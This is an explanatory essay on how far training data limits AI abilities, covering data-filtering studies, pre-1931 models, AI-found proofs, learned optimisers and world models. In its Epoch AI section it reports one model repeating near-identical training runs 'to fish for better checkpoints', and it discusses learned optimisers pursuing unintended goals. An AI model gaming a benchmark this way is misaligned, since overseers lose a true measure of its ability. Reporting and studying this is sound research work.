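The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion adjustable values, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and maintained its performance in other subjects. When writing answers to common health questions, it was right at most a tenth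 as often as the unfiltered model. In one answer, a model trained on filtered data described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Across models of very different sizes, Rathi and Radford found that the filter held larger models back more, even though larger models might be expected to work out the missing material from what is left. They warn that this could reverse in models far bigger than theirs, which might learn a lot from the few passages that slip through. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to relearn the medicine.

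The experiment also helps separate the effect of data scope from that of the training objective. In one version, the model could read the medical words, but its predictions of them didn't count in training, so only the objective changed. In the other version, the researchers also replaced the words with a blank. Restoring the model's medical ability then took about four times as much text as in the first version. The first model had apparently learned something useful from reading words it was never trained to predict.

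Data filtering also works on data other than text, though the evidence is thinner. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, learned from DNA sequences. Its developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in the training data but left out those that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) is therefore only partly right that the data contains no viral genomes, as is *GENERator* (2025) in describing Evo 2 as covering viruses. Another group later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses, and its predictions improved somewhat even for viruses not in the new data.

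### Models that have read nothing recent

Limiting training data to text from before a certain date removes far more than one subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie* a language model with 13 billion adjustable values, trained only on English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. For comparison, they trained a second model on the modern web, using the same design and the same amount of computing.

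The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie was clearly worse on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved once the researchers dropped questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Transcription errors in the training data may explain much of the remaining gap. In a separate test, models learned only 30% as efficiently from old pages transcribed by conventional software as from the same pages transcribed by people.

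Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked talkie and several similar models about 1,744 historical events. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right year and added something not in the question. Talkie answered correctly for 34.5% of the events before its cut-off and none of the 1,025 after it. Their own model, TypewriterLM, which was trained on text up to 1913, recalled only 6.2% of the earlier events, so its failure to recall later ones is weaker evidence.

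Some later material leaked into both models' training data. Talkie learned some facts about the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a publication that began before 1913 and kept its original date in the library's records. Rathi and Radford recall a similar surprise with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned basic French from scattered quotations in English web pages. Developers who believe that their data covers only one subject may not have checked it closely enough.

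Unfamiliar wording can also lower a model's score on a skill it has. Luo and colleagues tested models on choosing the sensible next step in everyday activities such as cooking and fishing, using both the original test and a version that another model had rewritten in old-fashioned prose. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, scored 66% on the original and 54% on the rewritten version, while TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%. The activities were much the same in both versions, so a change of style alone can lower a modern model's score by 12 percentage points.

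Restricting a model's training data to one period doesn't make it the best model of that period, either. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well language models represent the past. Talkie's basic version was the best of the models compared at judging which answers were likely for the time. But when the models had to write their own answers to questions about the period, Talkie's chat version scored 23 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Gemini is a far stronger model overall, so this is not a fair test of how much the range of training data matters. It does show that training on a single period gives a model no special advantage in knowledge, even of that period.

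### Missing facts and missing skills

A model can supply almost none of the facts missing from its training data. However capable it is in general, it can't report who won an election held after its last document was printed. It might infer some missing facts from others, and Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Talkie is far from able to make a discovery of that kind.

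Missing facts are also the easiest to restore. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions about the removed biology and placed a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models did well on these questions without further training. They lacked the facts but could still read and use a scientific abstract. A filtered chatbot with a search engine may therefore lack very little in practice.

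Skills behave differently, because a model can learn some of them from almost any large body of text. This is why talkie can understand a paragraph and do sums. Programming is a harder case, since talkie's training text predates the digital computer. Levine and colleagues showed their models trained on pre-1931 text some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

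So a model can have a weak form of a skill missing from its training data, even though it knows nothing of a missing fact, and in these models the skill improves slowly with size. But giving a model examples of a missing skill helps much less than giving it missing facts. The filtered models could answer questions about biology when given a page of it, while several example programs did not make talkie's relatives competent programmers. Further training helps, though perhaps not completely. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models of nineteenth-century Polish, cites earlier work by Luu and colleagues in which additional training recovered only part of what outdated models had lost across eight tasks.

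Filtering training data can affect a model's tendencies differently from its knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic writing, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. If they are right, leaving out bad examples works well for keeping knowledge out of a model but poorly for making it behave well.

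A model trained without the relevant data, then, reliably lacks detailed knowledge and complicated skills until someone supplies them. How long that takes depends heavily on what else the model has learned. Filtering removed less than a tenth of the filtered models' documents, and they could still read, so one page of text was enough to fill a gap. A network trained only on driving can't read. Before it could use a textbook on contract law, someone would have to teach it English, which might take about as much data and computing as building a language model from scratch. For a car with such a network, premise 1 is close enough to true for the first speaker's purposes.

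## Does a language model escape the limit set by its training data?

Chatbots translate contracts, plan holidays and write working programs, although most of their training consisted of one task, predicting the next word of a text. The second speaker concludes that a system's training is a poor guide to its abilities, which would make premise 1 false. If a model trained to predict words can learn to program, perhaps a driving model could also learn to do something other than drive. Whether that follows depends on why predicting words produces such varied abilities.

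### Why predicting the next word teaches many skills

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens.) The training program then scores the model on the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a probability of p, its error in bits is

$$\text{error} = -\log_2 p$$

A model that was certain and right has an error of zero. Each time p halves, the error rises by one bit.

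Suppose the training text contains this passage: "The coach had 52 seats, and 17 of them were empty. At the next stop nine passengers got off and nobody got on, so the number still on board was". The next word is "26". The model's error in predicting that word depends on how much it has learned.

| What the model has learned | Probability of "26" | Error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 99 comes next | 1.0% | 6.6 |
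| The number can't be larger than the number of seats | 1.9% | 5.7 |
| There were 35 passengers before the stop, and some left | 2.9% | 5.1 |
| How to do both subtractions, with 95% confidence | 95% | 0.07 |

Grammar and some knowledge of coaches reduce the model's error from 6.6 bits to 5.7. To remove most of the remaining error, the model has to calculate 52 − 17 − 9. The training program only adjusts the model's values in whatever direction reduces the error. Nobody instructs the model to subtract, but values that let it subtract give a lower error.

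Memorising the answer would also work for this one passage, but changing the numbers gives tens of thousands of versions, and a method of subtraction handles them all, including those nobody has written yet. Models also learn rough shortcuts, like the one in the second row, when these reduce the error.

Other kinds of text train other skills in the same way. In the record of a chess game, the next move depends on where the pieces are. When a web page shows a short program followed by its output, predicting the output means working out what the program does. The last paragraph of a court judgment depends on the arguments before it, and the next step in a repair manual depends on what the mechanic is trying to achieve. The model uses the same set of adjustable values for all of these texts, so subtraction learned from puzzles about coaches can also reduce its error on invoices. Researchers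 call it transfer when training on one task improves performance on another.

A model that predicts a weak chess player's moves well should predict the blunders too, so good prediction is not quite the same as good performance. But prediction can also require more skill than the writer had. A web page might list large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but to predict the primes, a model has to factor the large number, which is far harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued along these lines in 2023 that a system trained to predict human text is not limited to human ability. However, training is not guaranteed to produce such a skill.

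### Learning from the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was an early sign that a model trained only to predict text could do other tasks. Its developers trained it on about eight million web pages, then tested it on translation, summaries and questions about a passage. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the web often write that before a short version. GPT-2 could do these tasks without being trained for them, though it did most of them badly.

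GPT-3, released in 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. This ability is called in-context learning. The model's adjustable values stay the same, and the examples affect only the current answer. Training on next-word prediction encourages in-context learning because documents have patterns of their own. Someone who reads the first twenty entries of an unfamiliar price list can guess the layout of the next one, and a model that can do the same makes better predictions. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of numbers, and the models learned in context which function they had been given.

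Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic after showing it some solved examples. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the test's additions and found only 17, so the model can't have copied most of its answers from there. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one. It got less than 10% of five-digit additions right. GPT-3 had learned to solve additions that weren't in its training data, but it hadn't learned a method that works reliably for numbers of any length.

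In-context learning is less reliable when the model has to learn from its own attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. Newer models have since learned the simpler games in ARC-AGI-3 at least as efficiently as people.

### From predictor to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop:

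1. The program gives the model a goal, such as fixing a fault in some software, and a list of commands it may use.
2. The model writes a continuation, which may include a command to open a file.
3. The program recognises the command, carries it out and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text, perhaps with a change to the file and a command to test it.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the model writes that the job is finished.

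The model still continues a text at every step, but its continuations now change files, and the results affect what it writes next. Training text also prepares a model for this role, because many web pages describe a problem, what someone tried and what happened. Developers then train models further on tasks of this kind.

The loop removes an output limit without adding much knowledge. It works well only because the model has already learned a lot about software and plans. The same loop around a chess network would produce only chess moves.

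### Two readings of the objection

The second speaker's claim has two possible readings, which make different predictions. The no-limit reading is that a capable system can learn to do kinds of things its training data doesn't cover. The broad-data reading is that training data does limit a language model, but covers so much that users rarely run into the limit.

| | No-limit reading | Broad-data reading |
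|---|---|---|
| A simple problem of an unfamiliar kind | The model usually copes | The model often fails |
| Removing a subject from the data | The model works much of it out anyway | The model loses the subject |
| New research results | Some need ideas that are nowhere in the data | All are built from ideas in the data |
| A model trained only on driving | It might gain other skills | It can only drive |

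The last row matters most for cars. On the broad-data reading, the second speaker accepts premise 1 and only explains why chatbots are an exception in practice. The filtering experiments have tested the second row, and their results favour the broad-data reading, at least for detailed knowledge.

### Failures outside the training data

The first row is hard to test on a commercial model because few people outside the company can check whether a supposedly new puzzle resembles something in the training data. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on data they controlled completely. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their examples were short strings of letters and rules for changing them, such as moving every letter 13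 places along the alphabet or rotating the order of the letters.

The models did very well on puzzles like those in their training. Zhao and colleagues then changed the task (for example, by combining rules in ways the models had not practised), the length of the puzzle or the format of the question, and performance dropped sharply. On new combinations of rules, the models almost never got the whole solution right, even when they had practised each rule separately. Sometimes they wrote sensible steps and then a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues call the reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. A small amount of further training on the new kind of puzzle largely fixed the problem, as the broad-data reading would predict.

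That phrase is too strong for large language models. The models in the experiment were tiny and trained only on letter puzzles, so they had little to draw on when a puzzle changed. The experiment is better evidence about systems trained on narrow data, such as a car whose network was trained only on road data.

Epoch AI, a research group, asked two much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to run experiments, but had no internet access.

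On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its technique also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for that. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well.

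This result supports the broad-data reading less strongly than it first appears to, because models fell short even when they knew the human method. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match it when the testers supplied the paper's full text. If missing data had been the main obstacle, access to the paper should have removed it. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

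### Results that were in no training set

In the same month, AI systems did find important new ideas in theoretical computer science. One result concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. A clever method takes roughly n² steps. The other concerns all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard method takes about n³ steps for n points.

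Most experts believed that no method could bring the exponent below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for APSP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on two computer scientists' blog, includes a draft from two years earlier that gives the usual reasons. Many people had looked for a faster method and failed, and a faster method for either problem would also have sped up 15 or 20 others. According to the draft, this was not mathematical evidence.

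An internal Anthropic model found faster methods for both 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, and ignoring everything but the exponent, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps. The practical gain is negligible, but the result contradicts the hypotheses that these exponents could not be lowered below 2 and 3.

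Three weeks later, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted another standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In 3-SAT, the task is to set n switches on or off so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time for this task must grow exponentially with n. An internal Claude model found a method whose worst-case time grows more slowly.

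The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. When an Anthropic employee first challenged Claude to prove it, Claude failed but raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an AI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis in November.

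Their proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independently written checkers accepted the proof, and that a team at Anthropic soon rewrote it in about 76,000 lines.

No training set contained any of these proofs, because nobody had found them yet. The training data on 3SUM would mostly have misled the model by suggesting that a faster method didn't exist.

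### Were these results recombinations of known ideas?

To a large extent, yes. The proof about 3SUM adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying tables of numbers so that it calculates only the entries that are needed. Researchers had already shown that a fast enough way of doing this would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths.

Vassilevska Williams and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the same approach with other multiplication methods, but it failed. Akmal's notes had gone unused since 2023. After seeing the AI proof, Vassilevska Williams gave the notes to two publicly available models, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, together with Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating some related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. With one more prompt, each found the fast method that was still needed for 3SUM. Without the notes, neither model refuted the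 conjectures in three attempts.

So two public models could combine the right ingredients once someone had chosen them, but couldn't find the approach for themselves, whereas the internal model did. This suggests that choosing what to combine was the hard part, though the sample is small, with a single run of each model using the notes.

The Riemann proof also uses a lot of existing mathematics. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, as Kai Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge and Claude's discovery looks more like a new connection. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, lists among the proof's tools theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical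 function into another, and Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of equations. Number theorists had used both for decades.

The proof used its ingredients in a new way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which the mathematician had the idea of combining two approaches and guided Claude to the right setting. Claude then proposed a chain of theta lifts whose length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. The timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had announced only weeks earlier, so some of the ingredients were probably too recent for Claude's training data and came from the prompt.

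A defender of the broad-data reading can therefore say that all the ideas needed were already available, but the same is true of most human mathematics. If any new arrangement of old ideas counts as "covered by the data", then almost no discovery could count against the data limit, and we can infer little from the limit about what a system can do.

In experiments with small models, Zhao and colleagues' models failed on new combinations of rules they had been trained on, and Yadlowsky and colleagues' model struggled with the sum of a line and a sine wave. If training data limited all models in that way, the model that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis should have failed too. Its success shows that large language models can combine ideas in ways that their data doesn't demonstrate. A weaker limit remains, because a model still needs suitable ingredients from its training, its prompt or its own experiments.

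Companies also choose which results to announce. OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, according to Kai Williams, and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. The number of failures matters for judging how reliably models make discoveries, but a single correct proof shows that they can make them.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The models that produced these results were trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Unlike next-word prediction, which rewards a model for matching what someone wrote, reinforcement learning rewards it for what works, even if nobody has ever written it down. AlphaZero learned chess this way.

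A language model can learn from its own attempts at a problem only if some of them succeed. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. A thousand attempts will produce about ten correct solutions, and training on these can make similar solutions more common. If the model succeeds only once in a billion attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce none. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because some chess games end in a win even when both sides play very badly, and it could learn from those games. Pretraining on text enables a language model to solve some problems at the start, and developers can then move on to harder ones as the model improves.

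Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its pretraining. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when both had hundreds of attempts. Training had mostly made existing skills more reliable. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. Both groups used models far weaker than today's, but their results suggest that short training mainly brings out skills a model already has, while long training can add new ones.

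Reinforcement learning also makes models uneven, because it works best on tasks that are easy to score with certainty. A computer can check a proof in Lean or run tests on a program, but it can't easily score a wedding plan. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Kai Williams thinks this ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own office.

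Epoch AI's invention task complicates Yudkowsky's prediction because it had a measurable score. But each experiment was slow and expensive, and the scores were so noisy that a useless method could look good. A proof checker gives a definite answer at much lower cost. The two models tested on Epoch AI's task were also older than those behind the autumn's proofs, so the result may not hold for newer models.

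The no-limit reading is too strong, and the broad-data reading overstates how much language models depend on examples. But neither the proofs nor the programs that chatbots write show that a model can become competent in a field without any of its ingredients. A language model starts with a vast range of ingredients and can read more in its prompt. A network trained only to turn road footage into steering has neither advantage, so chatbots are poor evidence that a car running such a network could learn to do anything but drive.

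## Can training on one narrow task produce a general agent?

Training a network only to drive could give it more general abilities if those abilities helped it drive well. Good drivers plan ahead and predict what other people will do. If the network developed a general method of planning because it reduced errors on the road, it might be able to plan other things too. Its engineers would not have asked for this ability and might not notice it, because the car would seem to drive well.

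Experiments give fairly good evidence that training on a narrow task can produce planning inside a network, but almost no evidence that this planning works outside that task.

### When training favours search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the best-known account of this worry. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

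The training program is an optimiser because it searches for adjustable values that reduce the error. The values it finds usually make the network follow rules of thumb, such as braking when the car ahead brakes. But they could also make the network run its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Such a network is a learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser.

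Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so search has no advantage there. Chess has far too many positions for a ready-made response to each, and a search can find a move in a position that never came up in training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect learned optimisers mainly in tasks with very varied situations. Their toy model adds up the effort that goes into getting each situation right:

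$$\text{effort per situation} = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

- N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different response.
- P is the total effort the training program can spend.
- x is the effort that the network's own search contributes in each situation.
- f(x) is the training effort needed to build that search.

The training program must divide its remaining effort among all N situations, whereas the search can apply all of its effort to whichever one comes up. Suppose P is 1,000, each unit of search takes ten units of training effort, and the network can do at most 50 units of search.

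| Situations (N) | Heuristics only (x = 0) | With full search (x = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 |

With more than ten situations, search is a better choice than heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, one of which is that no response helps in more than one situation. On a road, braking for a cyclist is much like braking for a pedestrian, so heuristics cover more situations than the formula allows.

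They also describe how search might arise from training data with very little variety. Suppose a network has to learn the way through one long maze. A general method of solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn. If training strongly favoured short descriptions, it might find the general method and produce a network that can solve any maze. This is the strongest theoretical case for generality arising from narrow data. However, training changes a network in small steps, and it might never reach a complete search method because half of one may be useless. A limit on computing time also favours heuristics over search, which matters for a car because it has to react in a fraction of a second.

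Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' tasks to make learned optimisers less likely, which is close to the first speaker's idea of safety. City driving is an awkward case because its purpose is narrow but its situations are extremely varied, and it involves predicting people. People make plans, so a network that predicts them well may need some mechanism for planning, which it could then use to make plans of its own.

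A learned optimiser might also pursue the wrong goal. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network could learn to head for red things instead of doors, and nobody would notice until it was put in a maze with a blue door.

### Planning inside narrow networks

Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers to appear mostly in systems more advanced than those of their time. Researchers have since found something similar in small networks that play games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues switched off the separate search in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, and found that its neural network still looked ahead to future moves in some positions.

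Leela's developers train the network to match the results of a search program, so its training partly encouraged it to look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences learned in training can override this look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, is better evidence that narrow training could produce a general agent. It learned by trial and error, and its developers gave it no model of the game. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it appears to search through sequences of future pushes and predict their consequences. But its internal model corresponds to the squares of the Sokoban grid, so it can't plan anything outside the game.

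Other researchers have tested directly whether the variety of training tasks matters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, a paper from 2023, describes transformers trained to predict numbers from examples. Each task was a different rule connecting inputs to outputs. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks in effect memorised them and failed on new ones. Small models trained on more than about 2,900 tasks learned much as they would have from an unlimited supply, and could handle new rules. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in several other settings.

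These results support Hubinger and colleagues' view that variety favours general methods. But the methods were "general" only in a limited sense, since every new task was another rule of the same type.

### Boards, maps and orbits

A system that plans needs a world model, which predicts how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. Researchers also use the term more loosely for an internal picture of the environment's current state. The classic example of this looser sense is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained it only to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The training records listed only the moves, but the model's internal activity came to represent the state of the board.

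Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the Othello model represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Editing these representations changed the model's moves accordingly, so the model was using them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven other language models on Othello and found that they also represented the board layout.

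A narrow task can therefore teach a network something about the world behind its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate such knowledge is in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. One model, trained only on shortest routes, gave the shortest route for 97% of journeys that weren't in its training data.

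Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the street map implied by the models' directions. The maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To see whether these errors mattered, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. They also tested a model trained on random wanderings through the city.

| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Valid routes, model trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, model trained on random routes |
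|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The model with the tidier training data was much more fragile, probably because its data rarely showed what happens after a wrong turn. Othello gave a similar result. A model trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. But even the model trained on random routes had an incoherent map. General models can have this problem too. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in the same study but often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible.

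A second study led by Vafa, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model could use what it had learned for a new task. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next, and its predictions were nearly perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, but Isaac Newton found the law of gravity, which explains those orbits and many other motions.

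The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They then looked for the formula that best described its answers, and found a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a planet's mass but not on its distance from the sun. The model had learned to continue orbits without learning how gravity produces them.

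The 2025 study also complicates the Othello results. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to report the whole board, the reported boards often had squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Training had rewarded legal moves, and the models had mostly learned only as much about the board as that required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that this failure with gravity can be avoided. They used a simpler set of orbits and made three changes to the design: they gave the model positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into thousands of bins, added noise to its training inputs, and restricted how far back it could look. A model given a long stretch of the orbit fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while one given only the last few positions developed an internal representation of forces, as in Newton's theory.

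None of these changes gave the model the law of gravity. A network trained on narrow data can therefore learn a real and general law about its subject if its design suits the problem, but the subject here is still orbits.

### A theorem about general agents

These experiments test whether particular networks contain world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain one, no matter how its developers trained it.

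The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can see the environment's state completely. The agent must have at least two possible actions and be able to get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and that it can follow goals made up of several steps, such as "reach the depot, then the bridge", or a choice between two such sequences.

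Under these assumptions, someone who only observes the agent's choices can work out the chance P that an action will lead to a particular result. The error in their estimate P̂ is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

- n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and must be more than 1.
- δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to n steps.

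In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. For example, it might have to choose between making an action succeed at most 70 times in 100 and making it succeed more than 70 times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. An observer can estimate how often the action succeeds by changing the number and seeing when the agent switches goals. Since the agent's choices reveal this information, the agent must contain it.

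Suppose that braking on a certain wet slope stops a car in time 90% of the time, and that δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 14 percentage points. With 101 steps, it is off by at most 4.5 points. For an event with a 1% chance, the limit at 101 steps is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the chance itself. This is worrying for cars, because an agent could be very competent by this standard without having learned that a rare event can happen at all.

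Richens and colleagues also prove that their result does not extend to short-sighted agents. If a goal depends only on the immediate result of the next action, an agent can pursue it perfectly just by knowing which action is best, and its choices need not reveal anything about the probability of each result.

A driving network that learns only to copy a human driver's next steering movement resembles the short-sighted agent, because training scores it one moment at a time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network will learn a world model, though it may still do so, as Othello-GPT partly did by predicting single moves. A system that can reach any address, reroute around roadworks and recover from mistakes is much closer to the agent in the theorem.

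The original proof assumes that the agent can see its whole environment, but on a street a parked van can hide a child. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The original proof shows that the agent contains a world model, but not that it uses the model to plan.

The theorem shows that an agent with many goals needs a world model. This doesn't support the worry about cars, because it doesn't imply that a system with a world model will have many goals, or that its model covers anything beyond its own environment. For example, a perfect model of traffic contains no contract law.

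Richens and colleagues point out that a good world model can help find good actions for any well-defined objective in its environment, so it could be used for more than its makers intended. A car that predicts traffic well enough to reach any address may already contain much of what it would need to follow another car through a city. The ability to follow cars would make it more general as a driver, and possibly more dangerous, but its abilities would still be limited to driving.

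### What a broad base adds

The results look very different when narrow training starts from a model that has already learned from broad data. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two simple games. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, and has about seven billion adjustable values. In Snake, the model steers a snake towards apples on a ten-by-ten board while avoiding a rival. In Rotation, it judges how far an object has turned between two pictures. The researchers then tested the model on other subjects.

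| Test | Before the games | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about pictures of 3D blocks | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| College-level questions in six fields | 45.7% | 47.7% |

Neither game contained equations or worked solutions. Training on Snake with randomly chosen "correct" moves brought almost no improvement, so the games did make a difference. The method also mattered, because the model's mathematics score fell to 38.0% when the researchers trained it to copy good Snake moves instead of rewarding its own attempts.

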